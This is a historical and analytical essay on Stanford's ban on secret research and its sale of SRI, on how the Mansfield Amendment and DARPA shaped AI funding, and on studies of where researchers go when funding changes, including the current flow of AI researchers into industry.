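- **Conversion.** A radical minority wanted Stanford to keep SRI, take control of it and turn it to more socially useful research.

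Ann Bauer and Harry Cleaver, two students on the committee, argued for control of SRI in a minority report. They noted that the trustees elected SRI's directors every year and could dissolve it at will, so the university already had the legal power to redirect it. They thought the majority had avoided the real conflict, which was between students and professors on one side and the trustees, many of them businessmen, on the other. Lyman, who also sat on the committee, described the ties with SRI as "gossamer-thin", because Stanford's academic administrators did not plan its research, run it or pay for it. The two accounts are compatible, because the trustees had power over SRI that the people running the university never used.

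A poll of SRI's staff showed little sympathy for any limits on contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford. One employee, however, wrote to SRI's president that the students were right to be outraged and that the university should keep the institute under new guidelines. The student newspaper also wanted Stanford to keep SRI, and the protesters planned an advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* to warn possible buyers that the institute was a bad risk.

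The Faculty Senate asked for more study and a decision by the autumn, according to A3M Reunion, but on May 13 the trustees chose to divest SRI without restrictions. They said they hoped it would take on a stronger social agenda by itself. They thought that special limits would cripple a first-rate research organisation, and that merging SRI with the university would go against its staff's wishes and commit Stanford to more contract research than suited an educational institution. Students responded by blocking SRI's annex in the Stanford Industrial Park. Police drove them back with clubs and tear gas and arrested sixteen people.

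SRI's early history supports the trustees' doubts about conversion, since the institute had lost money when it relied on civilian clients. The argument against covenants is less certain, because Stanford never tried them. A covenant would have covered only the forbidden subjects and left SRI's other military income alone. But Stanford would have needed a way to inspect secret contracts at a company it no longer controlled, and would have had to sue SRI over any breach.

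Under the terms the trustees presented in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, SRI would have paid $580,000 a year and taken about 43 years to reach the full amount. Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank*, from the early 1970s, reported that SRI had 2,600 staff and yearly revenue of $70 million, and that it still did highly classified research for the military.

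The sale did not end SRI's use of the campus either. In February 1971 a student group accused SRI of running war research on the Stanford Computation Center's computers. The group demanded that Stanford disclose all outside use of its facilities and stop their use for defence contracts, according to A3M Reunion. The openness rule did little to address this complaint, because it governs the university's own research programmes and SRI was an outside user.

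### One contract, two descriptions

In October 1969 students started a programme of courses on current issues, and one group used it to study how Pentagon money was affecting Stanford. They surveyed professors, interviewed military officials and collected the contracts. They then compared the professors' proposals with the summaries that Pentagon contract monitors had filed in a central database, the Defense Documentation Center. Two of the students, Glantz and Albers, reported in *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (1974) that 111 contracts were active on February 9, 1971. Of these, 96 were for research, worth $12.6 million in total, and 15 were for development, worth $1.5 million.

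The two sets of descriptions often did not match. Under one Army contract, Professor William Spicer was studying the electronic properties of amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms lack a regular crystal order. The Army's summary described the work as research on how these materials give off electrons, a crucial function in night-vision devices. Spicer called this a misstatement and said that no connection could be made between his studies and that function. He later conceded that his work might contribute to night vision, but thought this no more likely than if a civilian agency had paid for it. The Army's monitor stood by the summary. John Dawson, chief scientist of the Army Research Office, told the students that what counts as basic research depends on who is judging it.

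The Pentagon said the difference arose because its brochures did not ask professors to describe a proposal's military value, while its own staff had to record that value when screening projects for relevance. It also acknowledged that recent pressure from Congress to show military relevance had affected the wording. On this account, neither side was lying, and the monitors were adding a justification that professors had no reason to write.

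Glantz and Albers replied that the research had a military purpose from the start. The Army funded a proposal only if independent referees found that it had scientific merit and scientists in a military laboratory judged that its success would help their work. The research offices received four to ten proposals for each one they accepted, so they could choose the work they needed without pressuring anyone.

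The military sometimes funded research only for a by-product. The Navy supported Stanford's superconducting particle accelerator, although most of the physics had no apparent military use, because the refrigeration that kept the machine close to absolute zero could make radar and electronic warfare equipment more compact and efficient. The development contracts were more directly related to weapons. Two of them supported research on devices that delay a radar signal, and a trade journal explained how such devices could make an aircraft or ship appear farther away than it was.

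The audit offers good evidence that the Pentagon chose projects for military reasons, but weaker evidence that professors changed their subjects to suit the military. Glantz and Albers concluded that the money biased which projects scientists pursued. Their strongest support came from three Pentagon research officials, who told the students that without the military, laser physics at Stanford would have had less money and theoretical statistics would have developed in different areas. But the students could not observe what the same professors would have done with other money. They also opposed military research, although their count covered every contract rather than a selection of bad cases.

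The Senate's ban had been in force for almost two years when the students took their count, so the radar and night-vision contracts are examples of work that a rule against secrecy allows. A professor could publish everything and still be working on a problem that the Army had picked for its own reasons, which could themselves be secret. When monitors recommended funding, they had to certify that the proposal met a requirement in a classified document, which the professor might never see. Under the openness rule, the university must be able to publish the papers that establish a project, but these don't normally include the sponsor's internal list of needs.

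### The rule in 2026

Stanford still has the ban, under the title Openness in Research. Stanford's *Ownership and Distribution of Tangible Research Property* (1983), a memo to staff, quotes the resolution's statement of principle, which remains in force today in the same words. The rule now has several exceptions. Researchers may protect the privacy of people they interview, agree to keep a company's data confidential, and delay publication for up to 90 days so that a sponsor can comment or apply for a patent. Researchers running medical trials at several sites may delay publication for up to 24 months. The dean of research can approve longer delays in other cases, but professors may not involve students in a project if the delay could hold up the students' theses.

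The exception for national security is narrow. Some members of a team may use export-controlled information from outside sources, but only if it is peripheral to the project. A colleague who cannot see it must still be able to take part in all the intellectually significant work, and the team must expect to publish essentially everything. This protects foreign students in particular, because a project that relied more heavily on the information would exclude them.

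Staff use a list of questions in Stanford's *Export Controls* to check proposed agreements. They look for clauses that refer to export controls, limit participation by citizenship, restrict meetings to US citizens, or let a sponsor review papers for reasons beyond patents and its own confidential information. If any answer is yes, the agreement goes to the dean of research's office for a decision.

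The Senate made a larger exception in 1995, after complaints from the Department of Energy. The department owned the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory that the university ran, and wanted companies to be able to do confidential work there, as they could at its other laboratories. Stanford News Service's *Faculty Senate allows proprietary research at SLAC* reported that senators agreed without dissent to let companies use the center's X-ray source, provided no Stanford students or professors took part. Companies could have at most 15% of the beam time and had to publish any intellectually significant results within five years.

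The clearest test of the openness rule in military computing came in 2007, when sixty professors signed a letter raising concerns about the Army High-Performance Computing Research Center, a five-year, $105 million programme in which Stanford took part. The Senate's research committee reported in May 2008 that the programme complied with the rule, because no classified work would take place on campus or involve Stanford's professors. According to Stanford Magazine's *No Conflict Found in Army Agreement* (2008), the committee did not address the letter's ethical questions about military research. Because the rule covers the secrecy of research but not its purpose, Stanford can comply with it and still do a good deal of military work.

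The Senate has changed other research rules since 2025, but the latest version of the openness rule is still the one from April 2016. In February 2025 the Senate revised the rules on who may lead a sponsored project. Stanford also reported that professors who consult must now document that an outside client has received a summary of the professor's continuing obligations to the university. In January 2026 the Senate rejected new guidelines on authorship, and in April it amended the Open Access Policy, a separate rule on making research available to the public.

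### Should Stanford allow secret work again?

*Reinstate Classified Research at Stanford*, an undated opinion article in the conservative student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, revived Terman's argument from 1966. It argues that academic freedom should also protect professors who choose to do classified research out of patriotism, and that allowing this research would not force anyone else to take part. It adds that rivals such as China and Russia use their universities to develop military technology, and that Stanford could help the United States do the same.

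But a classified project also shuts out colleagues and students who never volunteered for it, and it shuts out more of them as secret funding grows. When secret contracts supplied a third of the research money in electronics, a student without a clearance had fewer projects to choose from, whatever the professor intended. The article concedes "to a certain extent" that secrecy reduces the free exchange of ideas, but argues that academic freedom depends on the military strength that classified research helps to provide. That is a reason for the country to have classified laboratories, but it does not show that they need to be inside a university.

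Supporters of repeal have a better point about the size of the harm. Only 19 of 582 theses were secret, and the 1967 subcommittee looked for damage to academic life and found little. But the subcommittee represented a faculty that depended on the contracts, and the thesis count leaves out the students who never joined a project because they could not get a clearance.

The article also accuses Stanford of hypocrisy for insisting on openness in American defence work while hiding the sources of some foreign money. The charge has some basis. Stanford's rule bars research contracts that conceal the sponsor's identity, but it exempts anonymous gifts that do not require a particular line of research and some private sponsors who want anonymity to protect personal privacy. Ending these exemptions would answer the complaint without allowing any secret research.

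The practical case for repeal depends on how much the country lost through the ban. It seems to have lost little, because when contracts moved to SRI in 1969, experienced staff continued the same kind of work nearby. The article presents more companies like Palantir and Anduril as a hoped-for benefit of classified research, but both defence firms were founded while the ban was in force. Repeal would mainly help professors who want to do secret work with Stanford students, in Stanford laboratories and with credit towards promotion. The Senate set out in 1969 to keep those parts of university life open.

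## What happened to university computing and AI when Congress limited military funding?

In November 1969, seven months after Stanford banned secret research, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use. The law had little direct effect on research funding, although it is commonly blamed for a collapse in AI funding in the 1970s. The Pentagon rejected projects that accounted for about 2% of its basic research money for the year, ARPA rejected none of its own, and Congress loosened the rule within eleven months. ARPA did push AI towards military applications in the 1970s, but it had begun to reorient its projects before the amendment. Tight budgets, a demanding director and some disappointing results probably mattered more to that shift.

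### How ARPA built the first AI laboratories

The Rockefeller Foundation, not the Pentagon, gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where AI took shape, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. But several participants did AI research with military support. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague that many regard as the first successful AI program. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started working on AI at MIT in 1957 under a verbal agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. In return, they supervised some of his mathematics students.

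ARPA made these small projects into large laboratories. Newell later wrote that nothing like ARPA's effort "had been in our wildest imaginings". In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, who thought AI would lead to better systems for commanding forces. He defined the subject broadly enough to include language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and graphics. MIT's Project MAC, which mainly aimed to let many people share one computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Carnegie Tech, now Carnegie Mellon, was the other early centre. Stanford became the third after McCarthy moved there in 1963 and founded a laboratory. ARPA increased its funding at Stanford in 1965.

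In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that ARPA funded well-connected groups without a formal competition or specific deliverables. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and he later went back to MIT to run Project MAC on ARPA's money before returning to ARPA for a second term. Haigh concedes that this looks too cozy by modern standards, but he credits the arrangement with spectacular results, including the beginnings of the internet.

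Historians disagree about how much the sponsor shaped the work. Paul Edwards argued that military concerns with command and control were fundamental to Licklider's vision of computing. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Both can be true, since ARPA may have chosen the field for military reasons and left the professors to choose the problems. The laboratories also had almost no other source of money if ARPA withdrew its support, because they needed expensive computers, they had no product to sell, and the NSF gave few grants for computing research.

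### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana thought the Pentagon should concentrate on its main business and leave general science to civilian agencies. His amendment became section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969), which authorised military spending for fiscal year 1970. The section barred the use of that money for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

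The amendment did not mention universities, and it allowed the Pentagon to fund basic research if its military use was obvious enough. Deciding what was obvious was difficult. Historians often wrongly describe the amendment as a ban on basic research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a later ARPA programme, summarises it as a provision that the Pentagon "conduct no basic research".

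On December 2, 1969, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered project managers to write a statement for every new or continuing project, explaining the research and its relationship to a specific military function. He told the services to end any project that had no such relationship. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the results. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) reported that the Pentagon had issued no common guidance. One official in the Pentagon's research directorate told the auditors he thought there should be no specific criteria.

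| Agency | Basic research projects reviewed | Disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 |

The reviewers often disagreed. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of the 28 current projects that its office in Durham, North Carolina, had rejected. The Navy's first reviewers, who worked directly with the projects, turned down five of 200 in general physics, but 47 were rejected in the end. In the Air Force, a single vote on a panel could disqualify a project. The Air Force's deputy for laboratories later restored 73 of 88 rejected projects in astronomy, arguing that the panel had not understood their possible uses in communications and surveillance.

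Some of the rejected projects show how widely the military had supported science. The Navy had paid for 14 years of research on preventing tooth decay through diet, and dropped it because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force gave up a study of migrating swans, which it had funded in the hope of avoiding collisions with aircraft. The Army had supported one mathematician's work for 15 years, largely because of his reputation.

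The immediate financial loss was small. The rejected projects accounted for $8.8 million of the $379 million available for basic research that year. The services cancelled only $2.2 million of the $8.8 million, and most of the rest was already committed. GAO warned that the yearly figure understated the effect because the military usually renewed projects for years. The 72 Air Force projects that were to receive $3.9 million in 1970 had already received nearly $19 million.

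GAO's breakdown by field does not list computing separately, so computing's losses outside ARPA are hard to count. Some losses did occur, since the National Research Council reports that several of the Pentagon's basic computer science programmes moved to the NSF as a result of the amendment.

### Why ARPA lost no projects

ARPA asked its managers to show that each project had at least one military application. It did not make them identify a specific military function, which both the law and the Deputy Secretary's order seemed to require. GAO thought several of the projects that passed were doubtful, including a large computing project.

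Researchers at two universities were building software to help behavioural scientists store data, analyse them and test models. ARPA had paid about $4.1 million and planned to pay $5.5 million more. According to the project's relevance statement, the methods could help to map the depth of harbours, manage spare parts, explain why a few fighter pilots in Korea shot down many enemy aircraft, and plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes. GAO replied that the project's purpose was to develop general research tools, which was the NSF's job. Military officials told GAO that nearly any project could count as relevant if described in the proper phrases. A year later, Stanford students compared professors' proposals with the Army's summaries of them and found the same gap between the purpose of the research and its stated military use.

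ARPA's director gave Congress another reason for the perfect score. He testified that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and had told their office directors to reorient work that would not make a real military difference. By his account, section 203 restated a standard ARPA already used and mainly added a requirement to document each project's relevance. He had an interest in telling Congress that ARPA was already complying, but his claim fits the timing of later changes. It would mean that ARPA's turn to defence started almost two years before the amendment.

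### The looser rule of 1970

Congress replaced the test on October 7, 1970. Section 204 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left the judgement to the Secretary of Defense. It dropped the words "direct and apparent" and "specific". But it applied more broadly, covering money from any act and not just that year's authorisation.

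The next section of the same law stated Congress's view that basic research needed more government support and that a larger share of that support should come through the NSF. The section provided no money, but GAO noted that the NSF's budget request for 1971 included an increase to pick up good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped.

Science for the People reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown loosened the restriction further in 1979 with a memorandum emphasising that basic research was of long-term interest to the Pentagon, so that almost any research could count as potentially useful. When academics asked George Gamota, the Pentagon's director for research, whether the amendment had stopped the Pentagon from supporting basic research, he answered, "No, absolutely not."

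### Was there a collapse in AI funding?

The National Research Council found that ARPA's support for the large AI laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", although ARPA asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Part of that pressure came from Lawrence Roberts's decision, after he became head of ARPA's computing office in 1969, to give AI its own budget line, which he then had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress.

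Roberts also put new money into AI after the amendment passed. In 1971 he committed $3 million a year for five years to computers that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The target was a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that could understand a small group of speakers in quiet surroundings. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But ARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the tests in advance, and they disagreed about what the results meant. In the mid-1970s ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, ended the programme without the five-year sequel that Roberts had planned. The speech researchers lost their funding because of the disputed tests, not because their work lacked a military use.

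The harshest change came under George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. He complained that DARPA had become "NSF West" and that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He required every proposal to explain what was new, how to measure success, and what the milestones were. According to Roland and Shiman, he cut basic AI research, drastically reduced speech funding and kept the computing office's total budget flat, so high inflation reduced what it could buy each year. In the early 1970s the office had spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied. Under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed, and in fiscal year 1980 basic research still received only 42%. These shares cover all of the office's computing work, so they do not show exactly what happened to AI.

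Heilmeier still supported some computing research. He backed a simulated Navy command centre that could run war games for the Pacific Fleet, and he promoted computers designed to run LISP, McCarthy's programming language for AI. Robert Kahn's research on linking computer networks also did well, because Kahn could show its military value. Professors who wanted to study intelligence without a deadline had a harder time getting support.

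Roberts blamed the amendment for part of the change. He recalled that it "forced us to generate considerable paperwork" and to take on more development work, so that the office could defend its mix of projects. His testimony is the best evidence that the law affected AI, because he ran the office at the time. It shows that the law changed how managers justified their programmes and, to some degree, what they funded, but not that they stopped paying for AI.

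Budgets were also falling for other reasons. By the mid-1970s, the Pentagon's support for basic research was nearly 50% below its 1965–66 peak after inflation, a decline that began several years before the amendment. DARPA's total funding fell steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976. Some of these cuts may reflect the same hostility to military science that produced Mansfield's amendment, but a smaller budget would have put pressure on AI funding however the law was worded.

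Criticism of AI research added to the pressure. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it to justify ending support for a laboratory in Edinburgh. The National Research Council links the report to an American review that led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), by then independent of Stanford University. But Saul Amarel, who later directed DARPA's computing office, said the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country".

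Haigh goes further and denies that the 1970s were an AI winter, a period when funding and confidence collapse. By his count, SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. References to artificial intelligence in books also rose through the decade. Haigh suggests that the idea of a winter came from the few laboratories that DARPA favoured, whose researchers were the most likely to write memoirs.

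Haigh's membership figures are good evidence that the community grew, but weaker evidence about research, because joining an interest group costs much less than running a laboratory, and a member might have had no research money at all. The community could also have grown while SRI or speech recognition had a bad decade. Haigh dates Congress's restriction to 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, but Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969 and had already relaxed it by 1973. If the amendment had caused a sudden collapse, the collapse should have come around 1970, when Roberts was preparing to expand speech research.

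### Strategic Computing and the return of the money

Kahn took over the computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He wanted above all to restore basic research. By 1982 the budget had climbed back to $82 million. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build computers with human intelligence, which strengthened the case for spending more. DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years.

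The programme paid for chips, computer designs and AI, and tied them to three military projects: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. DARPA hoped the projects would interest the armed services in AI and force researchers to solve basic problems along the way. It also increased support for graduate students. But about 60% of the money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. The programme was much larger than the basic research Kahn had asked for, and the government budgeted it as applied research.

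Figures in *Funding a Revolution* show the effect on all federal AI research, in millions of dollars:

| Source and type of research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, basic | 32.1 | 51 |
| Pentagon, applied | 56.5 | 178 |
| Civilian agencies, basic | 12 | 35 |
| Civilian agencies, applied | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

The Pentagon's basic AI funding rose by more than half in four years, while its applied funding tripled. Professors therefore had more money for basic research, although it made up a smaller share of the total. The National Research Council cautions that these labels are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, so some of the change may only reflect how projects were classified. Researchers did notice a difference in how DARPA worked. When it resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, it agreed on the tests with researchers beforehand and held yearly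 evaluations. Successful methods spread quickly among the competing groups and into commercial products, but this system may also have discouraged approaches that would not score well by the next evaluation.

Strategic Computing did not deliver all it promised, and contractors struggled to meet the main projects' milestones. Cheaper workstations also destroyed the market for specialised AI computers. The downturn that followed in the late 1980s is the one historians agree to call an AI winter. It came after a surge in military spending, and Congress had imposed no new restriction.

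By then, a committee of theoretical computer scientists estimated, support from the four main federal sources had risen from more than $50 million in 1976 to over $500 million, before adjusting for inflation. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reported that the committee saw no end to the growth but raised serious questions about the Pentagon's very large share and the influence that came with it. Theorists had a particular reason for concern, since mathematical work on what computers can and cannot do rarely leads to a demonstration for military officials.

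DARPA's next major shift took money away from universities. The *New York Times* reported in April 2005 that DARPA's spending on computer science at universities had fallen from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004. Its total computer science budget had risen slightly, from $546 million to $583 million, so the universities' share dropped from 39% to 21%. DARPA's explanations included a greater need for classified work after the September 11 attacks and more reliance on companies. For professors who wanted to publish, this was worse than Heilmeier's requirement that they promise results by a certain date, because classified projects were closed to most of their students.

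### Did the law make the remaining money more military?

Mansfield wanted to reduce the military's influence over science, yet in the following decade military funding for AI became more closely tied to military uses. The amendment contributed to this by making managers record a military purpose for every project. ARPA met the requirement by adding a section on relevance to all its funding requests from January 1970. Having to defend programmes on those terms gave managers a reason to prefer work with a visible application, as Roberts said he did.

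But the larger shifts did not follow the law closely. ARPA's leaders had started to demand military results by early 1968. Heilmeier enforced his rules from 1975, when the law required only that research have a potential relationship to a military function in the Secretary of Defense's opinion. The cut of 2001 to 2004 needed no act of Congress. Directors could get applied work under either wording of the law, and could usually justify basic research by describing it in the right terms.

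Mansfield planned to keep military research at the Pentagon and move general science to civilian agencies, so the Pentagon's remaining research should have looked more military. The plan also depended on civilian agencies taking over the rest, which they did only slowly in AI. Civilian funding for basic AI research nearly tripled between 1984 and 1988, but the Pentagon supplied 84% of all federal AI money in both years. A professor who disliked Heilmeier's questions in 1975 could apply for an NSF grant, but would have struggled to run a laboratory like MIT's or Stanford's on it.

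## Where do researchers go when military money or rules change?

When the Pentagon cut its funding of American universities in the 1970s, the young scientists it had supported became more likely than their peers to leave, and many went to companies. When Stanford banned classified research, the sponsors still wanted that work, so experienced staff moved to a nearby institute and brought contracts with them. AI researchers are now leaving universities in large numbers even though Pentagon spending there is rising, because companies offer much higher pay and far more computing power.

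### The cut of the 1970s

In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) traced what happened to universities, scientists and inventions after the Pentagon cut its funding for university research. Between 1945 and 1970, the Pentagon was one of the largest sponsors of university research and the most important one in the physical sciences and engineering. Its university funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered.

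The Mansfield Amendment directly caused little of this fall, since the reviewers who applied it rejected few projects. Gross and colleagues describe a wider political retreat during the Vietnam War, in which Congress restricted what the military could fund and cut its budget. This account comes from their introduction, which is excerpted in the Good Science Project newsletter *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*.

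The economists combined about a dozen sources, mostly covering 1960 to 1990, including individual Pentagon and NSF contracts and grants, universities' accounts, and records of scientists, new PhDs, publications and patents. The most important is the NSF's register of scientists, because it shows which university scientists had Pentagon support in 1970, just before most of the cuts.

Gross and colleagues used the register to work out how much each university and field depended on the Pentagon, then compared the more dependent with the less dependent over the following years. Suppose most physicists at one university had Pentagon money in 1970 and few at another did. If the two departments had been growing at the same rate and the first then fell behind, the lost money is a likely reason. The method works only if the two would otherwise have kept growing at similar rates.

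Universities and fields that depended more on Pentagon money published less after 1970 and trained fewer PhDs, and the number of university scientists declined. Early-career scientists with Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities. Some of them became more likely to patent. Nationally, though, science-based innovation declined in the technologies most exposed to the cuts, and the United States lost some of its lead in the fields the Pentagon had supported.

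The military also lost out, as fewer PhDs entered the defence industry. Defence patents that drew on science rose at first in the most exposed technologies, then declined for a long time. One plausible explanation is that scientists who moved to companies brought unused ideas with them, but the supply of new ideas and newly trained people later shrank.

When MIT gave up its missile laboratory, the missile work continued under a new owner. Withdrawing money from open university research seems to have weakened military technology, but slowly, and to have harmed much science that had no connection with weapons. Defence patents rose at first, which would have disappointed opponents of the Vietnam War who hoped for a quick effect.

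In their abstract and the published parts of the introduction, Gross and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size. A rise in departures from 10% to either 12% or 30% would fit their description, and the difference would matter to a university deciding whether to give up a sponsor. They also give no separate result for computing in those sections. AI may have been an exception, since membership of its main interest group grew quickly through the 1970s.

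### What else was happening to the same scientists

Other sponsors cut back along with the Pentagon. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes severe cuts to federal science by the Nixon administration and a slump in American physics that lasted 15 years. Young physicists left the field in large numbers. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), which deals with space physics, adds that NASA's budget shrank substantially between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. A scientist who finished a PhD in 1972 recalled that "funding was almost nonexistent for myself and many colleagues". The scientist taught high school and then worked as a laboratory technician before finding a poorly paid research post.

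These cuts complicate Gross and colleagues' comparison. A physicist with Pentagon money in 1970 probably worked in a field that also relied on NASA or another shrinking federal programme. If that physicist left the university, it is unclear from the register which loss was decisive. Comparing scientists within the same field would help, but only if those without Pentagon money relied equally on the other shrinking sponsors.

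The method also cannot separate the reasons professors lost Pentagon money. Some lost a grant because the budget shrank, some because a reviewer saw no military use for their work, and others because their university had banned the contract or they no longer wanted it. The data classify all of them the same way, as dependent on the Pentagon in 1970. The study is therefore good evidence about what happens when a large sponsor leaves, but weak evidence about the effects of any particular law or campus rule. It may miss some effects of the campus rules, because the Stanford staff who moved with their contracts had left by the autumn of 1969, before the register's 1970 data were collected.

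Gains elsewhere may have offset some of the decline at the more dependent universities. If a Pentagon-funded chemist moved to a university that had little Pentagon money, the gap between the two universities would widen even though the country had lost no one. Gross and colleagues partly address this by comparing the United States with other countries, and find that the United States declined relative to them. But other countries were also building up their science in those decades, so the American lead might have shrunk anyway.

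Many physicists stayed in universities by changing their subject. *How Dark Matter Came to Matter* (2017), a history of the idea of dark matter, links a drop in defence funding for physics in the late 1960s to a movement of physicists into astronomy. Among astronomy staff with PhDs, the share who had earned them in physics rose from 26% in 1966 to 45% in 1970. Astronomy was also expanding because of the space programme, and its faculty nearly tripled between 1960 and 1970. The new jobs probably attracted some physicists who had not lost funding.

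### When the money stops for a short time

Later studies of funding cuts can follow individual researchers much more closely. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) links payroll records from every research grant at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017 to tax records, patents and medical publications. It opens with DARPA's cut to university computer science in the early 2000s, which the government justified partly by pointing to the growth of corporate funding.

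Babina and colleagues looked for programmes whose federal funding had been fairly steady for two years, fell by at least 40% in one year, and later recovered. On average, funding fell by about half and returned within three years. Such brief cuts are more likely to reflect political accidents, such as an unexpected budget shortfall, than a field in decline. The researchers then compared about 1,300 people who got most of their funding from a programme that was about to shrink with 16,700 whose programmes never had such a cut.

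After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers were mostly more basic and more cited. Their chance of joining a new high-tech company, which the economists treat as founding one, fell by about 80% of the average rate. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents were less cited and useful in fewer fields. These changes lasted even though the programmes' funding recovered.

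The 80% estimate for start-ups is much less certain than the 15% fall in publications because it rests on few events. In an ordinary year, only about 0.23% of the researchers, or about three in 1,300, joined a brand-new high-tech company. The direction of the effect is believable, particularly as it was strongest among graduate students and postdocs, who are the most likely to start companies.

Babina and colleagues think the change of sponsor matters more than the loss of money alone. A shortage of money would not explain why patents went up. Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, but their private funding rose by 29% in fields with some private money. Companies usually claim rights to the results in their contracts, while a federal grant leaves researchers much freer to publish or to start a firm. When a company owned one of the researchers' patents, that company had paid for the research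 in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

This result complicates the case for a university giving up Pentagon money to become more independent. If a company replaces part of that money, the research may become less open than it was under a Pentagon grant. But the sample is a poor guide to AI because it does not include MIT, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon, and the publications come from a biomedical database. The cuts were also temporary and involved all federal agencies, whereas a ban on military money would be lasting and affect one sponsor.

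Even a delay in funding can end a research career. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied people in laboratories that depended on a single major grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American sponsor of medical research. When a late renewal interrupted funding for more than 30 days, laboratory members became three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States afterwards, a 40% increase over an implied rate of about 7.5%. About half of the additional people without American jobs appear to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than people from laboratories with uninterrupted funding, and trainees were affected most.

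The NIH eventually renewed many of these grants, so a university's accounts could show little sign of trouble a year later. The professor would still be there, but the postdoc who ran the experiments might have left. Stop-work orders like those Wisconsin received in 2025 could have the same effect even where the government later reversed them, although they are more alarming than a late renewal.

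The wider cuts of 2025 have already changed what young scientists say they will do. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs after the government had terminated or frozen nearly $3 billion in NIH and NSF grants. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. Frightened people may not act on such intentions, and biomedicine does not depend on the Pentagon. But the responses fit the pattern of the 1970s, when researchers at the start of their careers were the ones who left.

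### AI researchers leave without a cut

AI researchers began moving to companies long before the cuts of 2025. 爱范儿's Chinese article *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI has sped up science and is also hollowing out universities", 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical report. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to companies and 41.6% to universities. By 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% to universities.

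The 2022 figures predate most of the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the current share may be higher. A 2026 working paper, which the article also describes, followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Those under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as those over 40. About 70% of those who moved were still at companies five years later.

The pay gap between companies and universities has grown sharply for top AI researchers. Yearly income for the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Universities have also lost much of their ability to do the largest experiments. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but have built less than 10% in the 2020s. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because she needed its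 data, computing power and budget for safety research on the most capable models.

Professors are leaving as well as students. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张, July 2026), which relays American reporting, names several who left that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on academic leave. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply and he expected most colleagues who took leave to stay in industry. The figure of 70% after five years suggests he is right.

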